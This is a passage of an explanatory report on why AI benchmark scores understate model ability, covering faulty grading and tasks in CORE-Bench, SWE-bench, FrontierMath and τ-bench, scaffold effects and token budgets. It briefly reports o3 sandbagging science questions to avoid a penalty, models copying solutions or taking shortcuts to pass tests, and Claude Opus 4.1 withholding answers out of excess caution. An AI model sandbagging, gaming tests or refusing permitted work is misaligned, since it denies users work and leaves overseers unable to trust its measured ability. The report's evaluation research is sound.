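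The grader also rejects the answer of an agent whose computer produces 96.12499100000001. Computers store most decimals approximately, and the last digits can change with the machine or software version. In these examples, the grader rejects an error of a hundred-trillionth when the result is perfectly stable, even though it accepts an error of nearly five points when the result is unstable.

Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. For every other numerical question, the interval of accepted answers was a single point. An agent that copied the printed number exactly still passed, which helps explain why the fault went unnoticed for over a year.

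### Faults that weak agents never reached

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then searched for further problems by reading agents' logs, with help from the AI log reader Docent. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading error | 7 | The answer key has a rounded figure from a plot, and the agent reports the full figure from a text file |
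| Unsolvable task | 4 | The paper's data are no longer online |
| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test dataset without making clear which one |
| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the key has the lowest |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can count rows in an existing data file without running the paper's analysis |

Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one fault. The team removed 16 of the faulty tasks, edited the other 15 and added 10 new ones. The repaired benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks.

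The new grader allows a small tolerance at each end of the interval, by default about one part in 100,000. That covers differences in the last digits, but the grader would still reject 96.12 in the example above. For some tasks, the team therefore listed several acceptable answers, such as the full and rounded values of a result.

In December 2025, the team checked the failures by hand, which is a good way to find right answers marked wrong but not to find shortcuts. Some of Opus 4.5's 42 passes may therefore have come from shortcuts, but most can't have, because the model later scored 89.7 percent in Claude Code on the repaired tasks.

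These faults would have been very hard to find in 2024. Agents then often got stuck installing the same software package again and again until they reached the cost limit. They rarely got far enough to give a right answer in an unexpected form or to find a shortcut. A few grading errors also didn't stand out when the best agent failed about 35 of 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code failed only ten, and eight of those failures turned out not to be its fault.

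One task asked which line in a plot was highest at a certain point. The three original runs of the code had all given the same answer. When several capable agents later failed the task without making any visible mistake, the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied from run to run.

### Does Claude Code suit every Claude model?

Carlini's runs covered three other Claude models, listed on the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. The table sets them beside the CORE-Agent scores, all with the original grading:

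| Model | CORE-Agent (percent) | Claude Code (percent) | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | +16 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 | +8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | −4 |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 appeared worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1. But Opus 4.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks in Claude Code as it did with CORE-Agent, a gain of 16, while Opus 4.1 solved four fewer. Each score comes from a single run, so the loss of four could be chance, but a gain of 16 is too large for that.

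The Princeton team offered two possible explanations in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. Either would explain why the newest model gained most.

The results on CORE-Bench v1.1 fit neither explanation well. They include Codex CLI, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which are wide because there are only 39 tasks:

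| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Score (percent) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 32 | 82.1 | 67–91 |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 35 | 89.7 | 76–96 |
| Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 39 | 100 | 91–100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36 | 92.3 | 80–97 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | CORE-Agent | 20 | 51.3 | 36–66 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | Codex CLI | 37 | 94.9 | 83–99 |

Opus 4.5's gap between the two scaffolds shrank from 16 tasks to three, and a gap of three could easily be luck. The newer Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold doesn't hold back strong models in general. GPT-5.4 solved 17 more tasks in OpenAI's own scaffold than in CORE-Agent, about as many as Opus 4.5 had gained in 2025.

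Removing bad tasks explains at most part of Opus 4.5's improvement in CORE-Agent. Only 10 of the 39 tasks were new, so at least 22 of its 32 passes were on tasks from the old benchmark, where it had previously passed only 19. The edited questions and the more lenient grader probably account for some of the rise, and different settings may account for more. Nadgir and colleagues gave CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. They also turned on extended reasoning for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. The published results don't separate the effects of these changes.

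The 42 percent score still understated what Opus 4.5 could do, because the model scored 78 percent on the same tasks with the same grader. The low score now seems more likely to have come from how the scaffold, the original tasks and the settings interacted than from CORE-Agent simply being a poor scaffold for this model.

### How a scaffold changes what a model does

Nadgir and colleagues examined ten runs with these three models, including some in an open-source scaffold called OpenCode. The runs contained 56 failures, which the team sorted by main cause with the help of a language model:

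| Cause | Claude Code (2 runs) | Codex CLI (2 runs) | OpenCode (3 runs) | CORE-Agent (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose or calculated the wrong number | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Gave up | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Couldn't install required software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fell back on reading an image or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rounding or format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
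| Total | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 |

GPT-5.4 caused 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures. It solved 17 of those 19 tasks in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting, and each of the 19 in at least one other scaffold. The low score therefore didn't mean that the tasks were beyond the model's ability.

One task was to rerun a program that classifies data and report a measure of its accuracy. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the program crashed for a different reason, and GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and ran it again successfully. Opus 4.6 also ran into broken links in CORE-Agent, but it deleted and replaced them.

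The models also got their answers in different ways depending on the scaffold. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 read results from an image of a figure in 62 percent of its runs, compared with 3 percent in Claude Code. For GPT-5.4, the share was 56 percent in CORE-Agent and 1 percent in Codex CLI. In the vendors' scaffolds, the models more often took the number from the program's text output or calculated it directly.

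Reading a figure can work well. Agents that did so after the paper's code had run cleanly passed 93 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those that had abandoned the original code and turned to a figure as a last resort. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to such last resorts. Their table lists only five of its failures that way, although some of the 14 wrong numbers may have come about similarly.

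When code broke, agents that found and fixed the cause passed 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for agents that rewrote the program from scratch. Models made direct repairs 82 percent of the time in Codex CLI and 49 percent of the time in CORE-Agent. The gap in pass rates was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both methods, so harder tasks don't explain it. But an agent may start rewriting because its repairs have already failed, so rewriting may not fully account for the lower pass rate.

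Some of the model's behaviors did not change with the scaffold. On one task, Opus 4.6 calculated the right value, 0.4929241, in three different scaffolds and submitted the rounded 0.493 each time.

Claude Code probably failed some tasks only because of its time limits. Five of its seven failures were timeouts, including one where Opus 4.6 had already calculated the right answer when its 45 minutes ran out. With the five hours that CORE-Agent had, it might have submitted that answer.

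The Princeton team now wants AI companies to disclose which scaffold they used for each published score. The scaffold's name may not be enough, because a scaffold can change between versions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench v1.1 was about 40 percent higher with Codex CLI 0.122 than with the later version 0.130.0, where the model ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

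## How often is a failure the benchmark's fault?

On some well-known benchmarks, more than half of the strongest models' remaining failures were probably on faulty tasks. CORE-Bench Hard is an extreme case, where eight of Claude Opus 4.5's ten failures in Claude Code were not the model's fault. Reviewers have also found faults in at least 16 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 30 percent in SWE-bench Pro, 42 percent in FrontierMath and half of the airline tasks in τ-bench.

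### How a hidden test rejects a correct repair

SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, where someone reported a problem and a developer later fixed it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how a task works:

1. The model gets the original report and the code as it was before the fix.
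2. It changes the code without seeing the tests that will decide whether it passes.
3. One group of tests checks the repair. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's version.
4. A second group passes on both versions, and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.
5. The model solves the task only if its code passes every test in both groups.

The third step usually causes the trouble, because the developer wrote those tests for one particular fix. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. An obvious fix is to make the setting work, as the user seems to want, but a model that does this fails the task. The library's developers decided to retire the setting instead, and the hidden test checks for the exact wording of their warning, including the version numbers. They settled on that wording in a discussion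 that the model isn't shown.

### The 2024 review

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could work on their own, so scores that were too low could hide a risk. It hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 both on how unclear the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem.

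The developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3 percent of the tasks and acknowledged that such a strict rule probably removed some good ones. It kept 500 and called them SWE-bench Verified. With Agentless, the best of the open-source scaffolds OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent on the new one.

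GPT-4o scored 16 percent on the whole benchmark and 33.2 percent on the tasks that were kept, so by a rough calculation it solved about 8 percent of the dropped tasks. If it had solved none of them, its overall score would imply about 50 percent on the kept tasks. The dropped tasks were much harder for it than the others, but they weren't all impossible.

OpenAI also checked whether the score had risen only because the new set was easier. It sorted the tasks by how long the developers thought a fix would take and compared scores within each category. Dropping long tasks would raise a model's average without changing its score on the quick ones, but dropping impossible quick tasks would raise that score too. Scores did rise within the categories, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. SWE-bench Lite, an older subset that its makers had chosen to be easier, showed no such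 rise.

This is good evidence that the original benchmark understated GPT-4o's ability, but it doesn't show that the whole gain came from removing impossible tasks. A vague description can make a task harder without making it impossible, and the time estimates were based on the assumption that each task was sound. OpenAI also removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, so the 16 and the 33.2 are scores on different tests.

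The choice of scaffold could matter even more than the choice of tasks. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7 percent with an early scaffold to 28.3 percent with a better one.

### The problems that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9 to only 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

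| Fault | Example | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail of the code that the description doesn't mention | A user wants a diagram tool to show type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", so any solution without a function of that name fails at once | 49 |
| The tests check for extra features | One fix dealt with three reported problems in a mathematical function. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three | 26 |
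| Other | | 7 |

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of all 500. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 problems, but o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject correct answers.

Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified was flawed, partly because the maintainers of each project had accepted every fix. Their approval is a good sign that a fix worked, but it is weak evidence that the tests would accept a different working fix.

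The same 82 faulty problems can make up a much larger share of a strong model's failures than of a weak one's. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 problems, so the faulty ones made up at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9 percent fails only about 95. If it failed all 82 faulty problems, they would make up 86 percent of its failures.

The real share is probably lower, because models solve some of these problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If the best model also solved those 31, the other 51 would still make up just over half of its failures.

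GPT-5.2's success on those problems is suspicious. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled, evidently from its training, that a later version of the software had added a setting with that name.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to see how much they remembered. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. For one problem, Gemini could do this when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training.

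These two faults push the score in opposite directions. An unfair test fails a model that solves the problem in its own way, but passes one that remembers the developer's solution. A score of 80.9 percent could therefore understate a model's ability, overstate it, or be about right by accident. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

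### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4 percent of all 731), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

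Most of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that accept only one implementation and descriptions that leave out requirements. Some descriptions also pointed models toward the wrong behavior. But one kind of fault, tests that check too little, raises scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. This was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the review by AI agents.

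Without those tasks, both methods put the share of tasks with faults that could fail a correct answer at 23 to 25 percent. If all of these were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 77 percent. But the best score had already reached 80.3 percent, up from 23.3 percent eight months earlier. Some models must therefore have passed tasks that OpenAI considers broken, by guessing or remembering what the tests required, or by taking a shortcut. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

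OpenAI does not report scores with the broken tasks removed. Plenty of evidence shows that SWE-bench Pro has faults, but unlike for the original SWE-bench, no one has measured how much they lowered any model's score.

### FrontierMath's wrong answers

Faults in FrontierMath seem to have lowered scores much more consistently. Epoch AI made this benchmark with funding from OpenAI. It had 350 original mathematics problems, of which the 50 hardest form Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest can take days. Models can reason and run code before they submit an answer, which a program checks.

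According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing firm, early human reviews suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with help from AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After people had checked the problems, the total came to 42 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes in the repaired version, released on 12 June:

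| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" but doesn't break them down by kind. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the blogger abvx mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one counts and mistakes in the checking code, but gives no source.

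Three errors that Epoch AI found in January are better documented. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes them in its list of changes:

- **A faulty grader.** Epoch AI re-marked the answers it had saved for one Tier 4 problem. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings had got it right.
- **A faulty question.** Old answers to another Tier 4 problem were no use, because the models had worked on the wrong question. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10 percent on the tier, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected version.
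- **A misstated public problem.** Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but it wasn't the question that the problem's author had intended.

Together, the first two repairs were worth about 4 points on Tier 4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, with no change to the model.

Errors like these nearly always lower the score. Most answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a model is very unlikely to guess. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, and a model's mistake will almost never match the key's. This fits Epoch AI's report that scores on the repaired version were higher across the board but the models' ranking was similar.

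### How much did GPT-5.5 gain from the corrections?

Only Digital Applied gives scores for the same model before and after the benchmark was revised, and it took them from secondary leaderboards. GPT-5.5, at its extra-high effort setting, went from about 35.4 to 72.5 percent on Tier 4. The article attributes the increase to correct answers that the old benchmark had penalized.

The corrections can't easily explain a rise that large:

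- A score of 35.4 percent on 50 problems is about 18 solved.
- The repaired tier has 43 problems. If all 18 stayed in and GPT-5.5 also solved every one of the 12 corrected problems, it would have 30 of 43, or 70 percent. That is the most the repairs alone could produce, and it is still below 72.5.
- More realistically, suppose that the 18 were all among the 31 problems without faults. That is a success rate of 58 percent, and GPT-5.5 would score about 58 percent on the repaired tier if the corrected problems were as hard as the rest.

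On this estimate, the repairs account for about 23 of the 37 points. The other 14 or so may have come from chance (the leaderboard gives a margin of about 7 points either way) or from different settings in the two tests. The two public problems, which Epoch AI normally leaves out of its scores, make little difference to these figures.

The old score was still far too low. If GPT-5.5 failed all 19 faulty problems, those problems accounted for about 60 percent of its failures on Tier 4.

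The article's other comparison, in which Google's AI co-mathematician went from 48 to 75.6 percent, is weaker because the first score came from a run without the computing limits that applied to other models. Claude Fable 5's score of 88 percent on the repaired tier doesn't measure the effect of the corrections, because the model was new and had no earlier score.

### Why pass and fail aren't enough

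A task that every model fails may be broken or just hard, and the scores look the same in both cases. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 problems that o3 couldn't solve consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them and no such fault in the other 56. No one could have reliably separated the two groups using only the results of those runs.

Repeating a test doesn't show whether the model or the benchmark caused a failure, because any flaw in the task will still be there on the next run. Testing better models helps only a little, since they may fail because the task is beyond them too, or succeed because they saw the solution in training. To find the cause, somebody has to read what the model did and compare it with what the grader required.

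### Half the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues worked through a full example on the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model. The agent can look up and change bookings in a database, and it must follow the airline's written policy. The grader compares what the agent did with an answer key. The researchers used results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all run in a simple scaffold from Sierra, which made the benchmark.

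They found three reasons why a capable agent could fail:

- **Errors in the database, tools or grading (8 tasks).** In one task, the tool that should upgrade a passenger's cabin changes only the price.
- **An answer key that breaks the policy (9 tasks).** Several keys require the agent to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel.
- **Unclear instructions for the simulated customer (8 tasks).** In one task, the instructions don't specify which reservation the customer wants to cancel.

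To find these faults, the researchers first selected tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time, and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. The second pattern is especially useful because better agents should do better on a task that is merely hard. If the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, however, an agent can pass by giving in to a pushy customer and will fail if it follows the policy.

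The researchers then wrote a rubric for judging each failed run. It covered three questions: whether the agent complied with the policy, whether it did what the customer could reasonably have wanted, and, if so, whether a conflict in the key, the database or the instructions explained the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to the logs through Docent, the AI log reader, and had to cite evidence for each decision. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand and judged 25 of the 50 faulty.

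Without those 25 tasks, the models' average pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five of five attempts, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The first figure is the average of the two halves of the benchmark:

20.8 = (40.0 + *x*) / 2

This makes *x*, the average on the faulty half, 1.6 percent. The agents almost never solved a faulty task five times in a row, so those tasks cut the overall score nearly in half and accounted for about 62 percent of the failures.

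Pass^5 is particularly sensitive to this kind of fault. Suppose unclear instructions mislead the simulated customer half the time, and the agent otherwise makes no mistakes. The agent would pass 50 percent of single attempts but would pass five in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated the models' performance by nearly 50 percent. That is probably about right, but it is less certain than the corrected score on CORE-Bench, where the team checked specific answers and found them correct. The 40.0 percent is the score on the remaining tasks. It would also be right for the whole benchmark if repaired versions of the other 25 tasks were about as hard, but nobody has tested this. The search also began with tasks that agents failed, so it was less likely to find faults that let wrong answers pass.

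The same benchmark had already produced scores that were too high. Kapoor and Stroebl tested a τ-bench scaffold that gave the model a few worked examples. They used AI to read the logs and found that benchmark data had leaked into the scaffold, which invalidated the results. They left the runs out of their analysis, although they had already spent a significant amount on them.

### Eight ways to get a low score

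From published evaluations and their own reading of logs, Kirgis and colleagues drew up a list of problems that can make a model look less capable or less useful than it is. In the first four, the score is a poor measure of what the model can do. In the other four, the score may be accurate for the test but a poor guide to how the model would do elsewhere:

| Problem | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Barriers in the test environment | Missing software packages held GPT-4o back on InterCode-CTF |
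| Faults in grading | Grading errors understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 percent on METR's HCAST tasks and Opus 4.5's by 17 percent on CORE-Bench |
| Refusals that count as failures | In a hacking test, models declined tasks outright or stopped working on them without explanation |
| Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions wrongly because it would be penalized for doing too well |
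| Limits of the scaffold | Better scaffolds raised strong models' results on SWE-bench by up to 20 percent |
| Limits on time or tokens | Agents in hacking tests kept improving as their token budget grew |
| Obstacles that stop every agent | Pop-ups and tests for telling people from bots block agents on the web |
| Partial progress that earns nothing | Some agents wrote useful tests for their own code but still didn't solve the task |

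The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by Kapoor and Stroebl, supplied much of this evidence. The project ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs, for about $40,000. It is one source for the finding that a high share of failures involve errors in using tools, but not all of those failures mean that a score understates what the model can do. The tester is clearly at fault only when a tool is missing or doesn't work, since a badly written command is the agent's own mistake.

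Conflicting instructions are a subtler problem. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs agents not to guess. Kapoor and Stroebl found that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, followed this so strictly that they gave no answer even after finding the right information, because they were uncertain whether it was enough. Kirgis and colleagues add that the scaffold's prompt encouraged the agent to return as much context as possible. A model that gives no answer is therefore following one instruction at the expense of the other, and the grader counts this as a failure.

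Scaffolds can also fail without visible signs. An update to OpenAI's programming interface broke several of them by removing an option they used with o3 and o4-mini. A software library that connects scaffolds to many companies' models didn't at first support GPT-5's reasoning.

Kapoor and Stroebl also found that some companies replace a model's weights without announcing it or changing the name testers use to access it. This makes it harder to show that an old score was too low, because the model may have changed between the original test and the retest.

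Surprisingly, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the project's runs, so a tester can't assume that the highest setting shows a model at its best.

### What log reading can miss

Reading logs is partly a matter of judgment, and careful readers disagree. After finishing their analysis of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues learned that a team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks. They compared its list, and those of the two AI judges, with their own:

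| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also on the researchers' list | Share of flags that agreed | Share of the researchers' 25 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

The AI judges missed very few of the faulty tasks, but one also flagged 12 tasks that the researchers considered sound, and the other flagged 9 such tasks. Deleting everything GPT-5 flagged would leave only 15 tasks. If the judge tends to attribute the agent's own failures to faulty tasks, the score on the remaining tasks would be too high. The AI judges are therefore better for a first filter than for a final decision. Even the two human teams disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks, so the finding that half the tasks are faulty is an estimate.

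Skeptics object that someone then has to evaluate the evaluator. Reading million-token logs several times is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behavior in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that a tester learns more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. The τ-bench results support the second point, because extra runs of the original benchmark would only have made a score that was too low by nearly half more precise.

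Building better benchmarks may not be enough, because some faults seem to become visible only when a model is good enough to run into them. Three developers checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before release, and at least 16 percent of the tasks still had serious faults. FrontierMath also had faults, even though expert mathematicians wrote its problems.

Judging a run also requires the complete instructions, which can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer may each add some. Sandbagging is even harder to spot. Researchers caught o3 doing it because the model wrote down its intention. If a model sandbagged without writing that down, its mistakes would look ordinary in the log.

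A log also doesn't show what would have happened if the task had been sound. Kirgis and colleagues warn against making causal claims without an experiment. A fault in a task is a good reason to discard the failure, but the model might have failed anyway. When Epoch AI reran its models on the Tier 4 problem with the faulty question, most of them still got it wrong.

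## How much do limits on tokens, steps and time hold scores down?

Limits can lower a model's score by more than ten points on some benchmarks and barely change it on others, even when the tasks are sound. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the token budgets on five well-known benchmarks. Average scores rose by about 12 points on two of them and by less than 2 points on the other three. Budgets mattered even more in AISI's simulated network attack, which no model finished until it had at least 30 million tokens.

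### How a run ends

A tester can stop an agent with a token budget, a cap on steps, or a timeout. If the test allows only one submission, the run also ends with the model's first answer, even if the model could have found and fixed a mistake in it.

A token budget can run out surprisingly fast, because an agent usually rereads its whole history before each step. Suppose the history grows by 2,000 tokens per step. In *n* steps, the model reads

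2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1)

tokens. One million tokens pay for about 31 steps and ten million for about 100, so ten times the budget buys only about three times as many steps. Compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, makes the budget last longer.

Readers often can't tell which limits applied. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), checked 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69 percent stated no token limit, 77 percent stated no time limit and 93 percent stated no step cap. Some of these tests may not have had such limits.

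A tester can see whether the budget matters by plotting the score against it. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Four attempts succeed, after 0.5, 2, 8 and 20 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The score is 20 percent with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40 percent with 5 million, 60 percent with 10 million and 80 percent with 30 million. The plot of these scores against budget is called an *inference-scaling curve* (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score mostly reflects where the tester stopped, and the model could probably do better with a larger budget.

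McFadyen and colleagues measured each curve's final slope over the last doubling of the budget. If a score rises from 58 to 60 percent between 5 and 10 million tokens, the slope is 2 / log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. They treated a curve as level if its slope was below 1 point.

### What larger budgets added

The study covered 12 models. The researchers tested six of them, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five general benchmarks. For two hacking tests, they reused AISI's earlier results for an overlapping set of ten models. They raised the token budgets, used compaction, and let a model submit up to 999 answers per run. Every general benchmark used the same simple scaffold, so a specialized agent might gain more.

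The table shows the average gain from the top of the usual range of budgets to the tested budget. Gains are in percentage points, except that HealthBench uses its own points:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
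| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | 2.5–50 million | 50 million | Not given | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | 10–100 million | 100 million | Not given | 3 of 5 |

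The time limits on most Terminal-Bench tasks probably lower scores by much more than the 1.3-point gain suggests. The benchmark's usual token range ends at 7.3 million because models used roughly that many in 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any of its tasks, but the median limit is only 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent.

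Flaws in SWE-Bench Pro may partly explain the low gain there, because more tokens don't help a model guess what an unfair test requires.

The FrontierMath result is encouraging but uncertain. The researchers used only the 12 public problems, so each one counts for more than 8 points, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. The gain also varied widely between models.

The usual budget was most clearly enough on HealthBench, where all six models' scores leveled off within 16,000 tokens. Models there have no tools and nothing to check their answers against, so extra tokens give them little new information. AISI thinks larger budgets help most where an agent can run code or try an exploit and see what happens.

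A curve that levels off doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, however. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92 percent of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer and the software stopped it. Most of these runs failed before using all their tokens, as with Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzles. A different prompt or scaffold might have helped the model make better use of the remaining tokens.

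### Why do newer models lose more?

A fixed budget can hide a newer model's ability to do tasks that older models couldn't. Suppose an old model solves four of ten tasks, using up to 2 million tokens on each. A new model solves the same four with 1 million tokens each, and four harder ones with 10 million each. Both score 40 percent with a limit of 2 million tokens per task, but raising the limit to 10 million lifts the new model's score to 80 percent and leaves the old model's unchanged.

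McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. On the five general benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models had more tasks within reach. They also solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. On four of the six benchmarks, they needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved, but the tasks they newly solved tended to be harder.

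Harder tasks usually need more tokens. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first.

Newer models' scores rose faster with additional tokens than older models' did, but only on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, a model's release date had little or no relation to how fast its score rose. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set.

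### Does it help too much to tell the model it is wrong?

In half of the general runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, gave it a partial score. The model arguably wouldn't get this help in real use, because a user with a hard question doesn't have the answer key.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this by giving the model only a neutral message, "Your answer has been saved", in the other half. The table compares the gains in points from larger budgets, as before, and from resubmission, which is the rise from the first answer to the best result after any number of answers:

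| Benchmark | Larger budget, with feedback | Larger budget, no feedback | Resubmission, with feedback | Resubmission, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 1.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 0.3 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| FrontierMath | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.5 | 8.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| HealthBench | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

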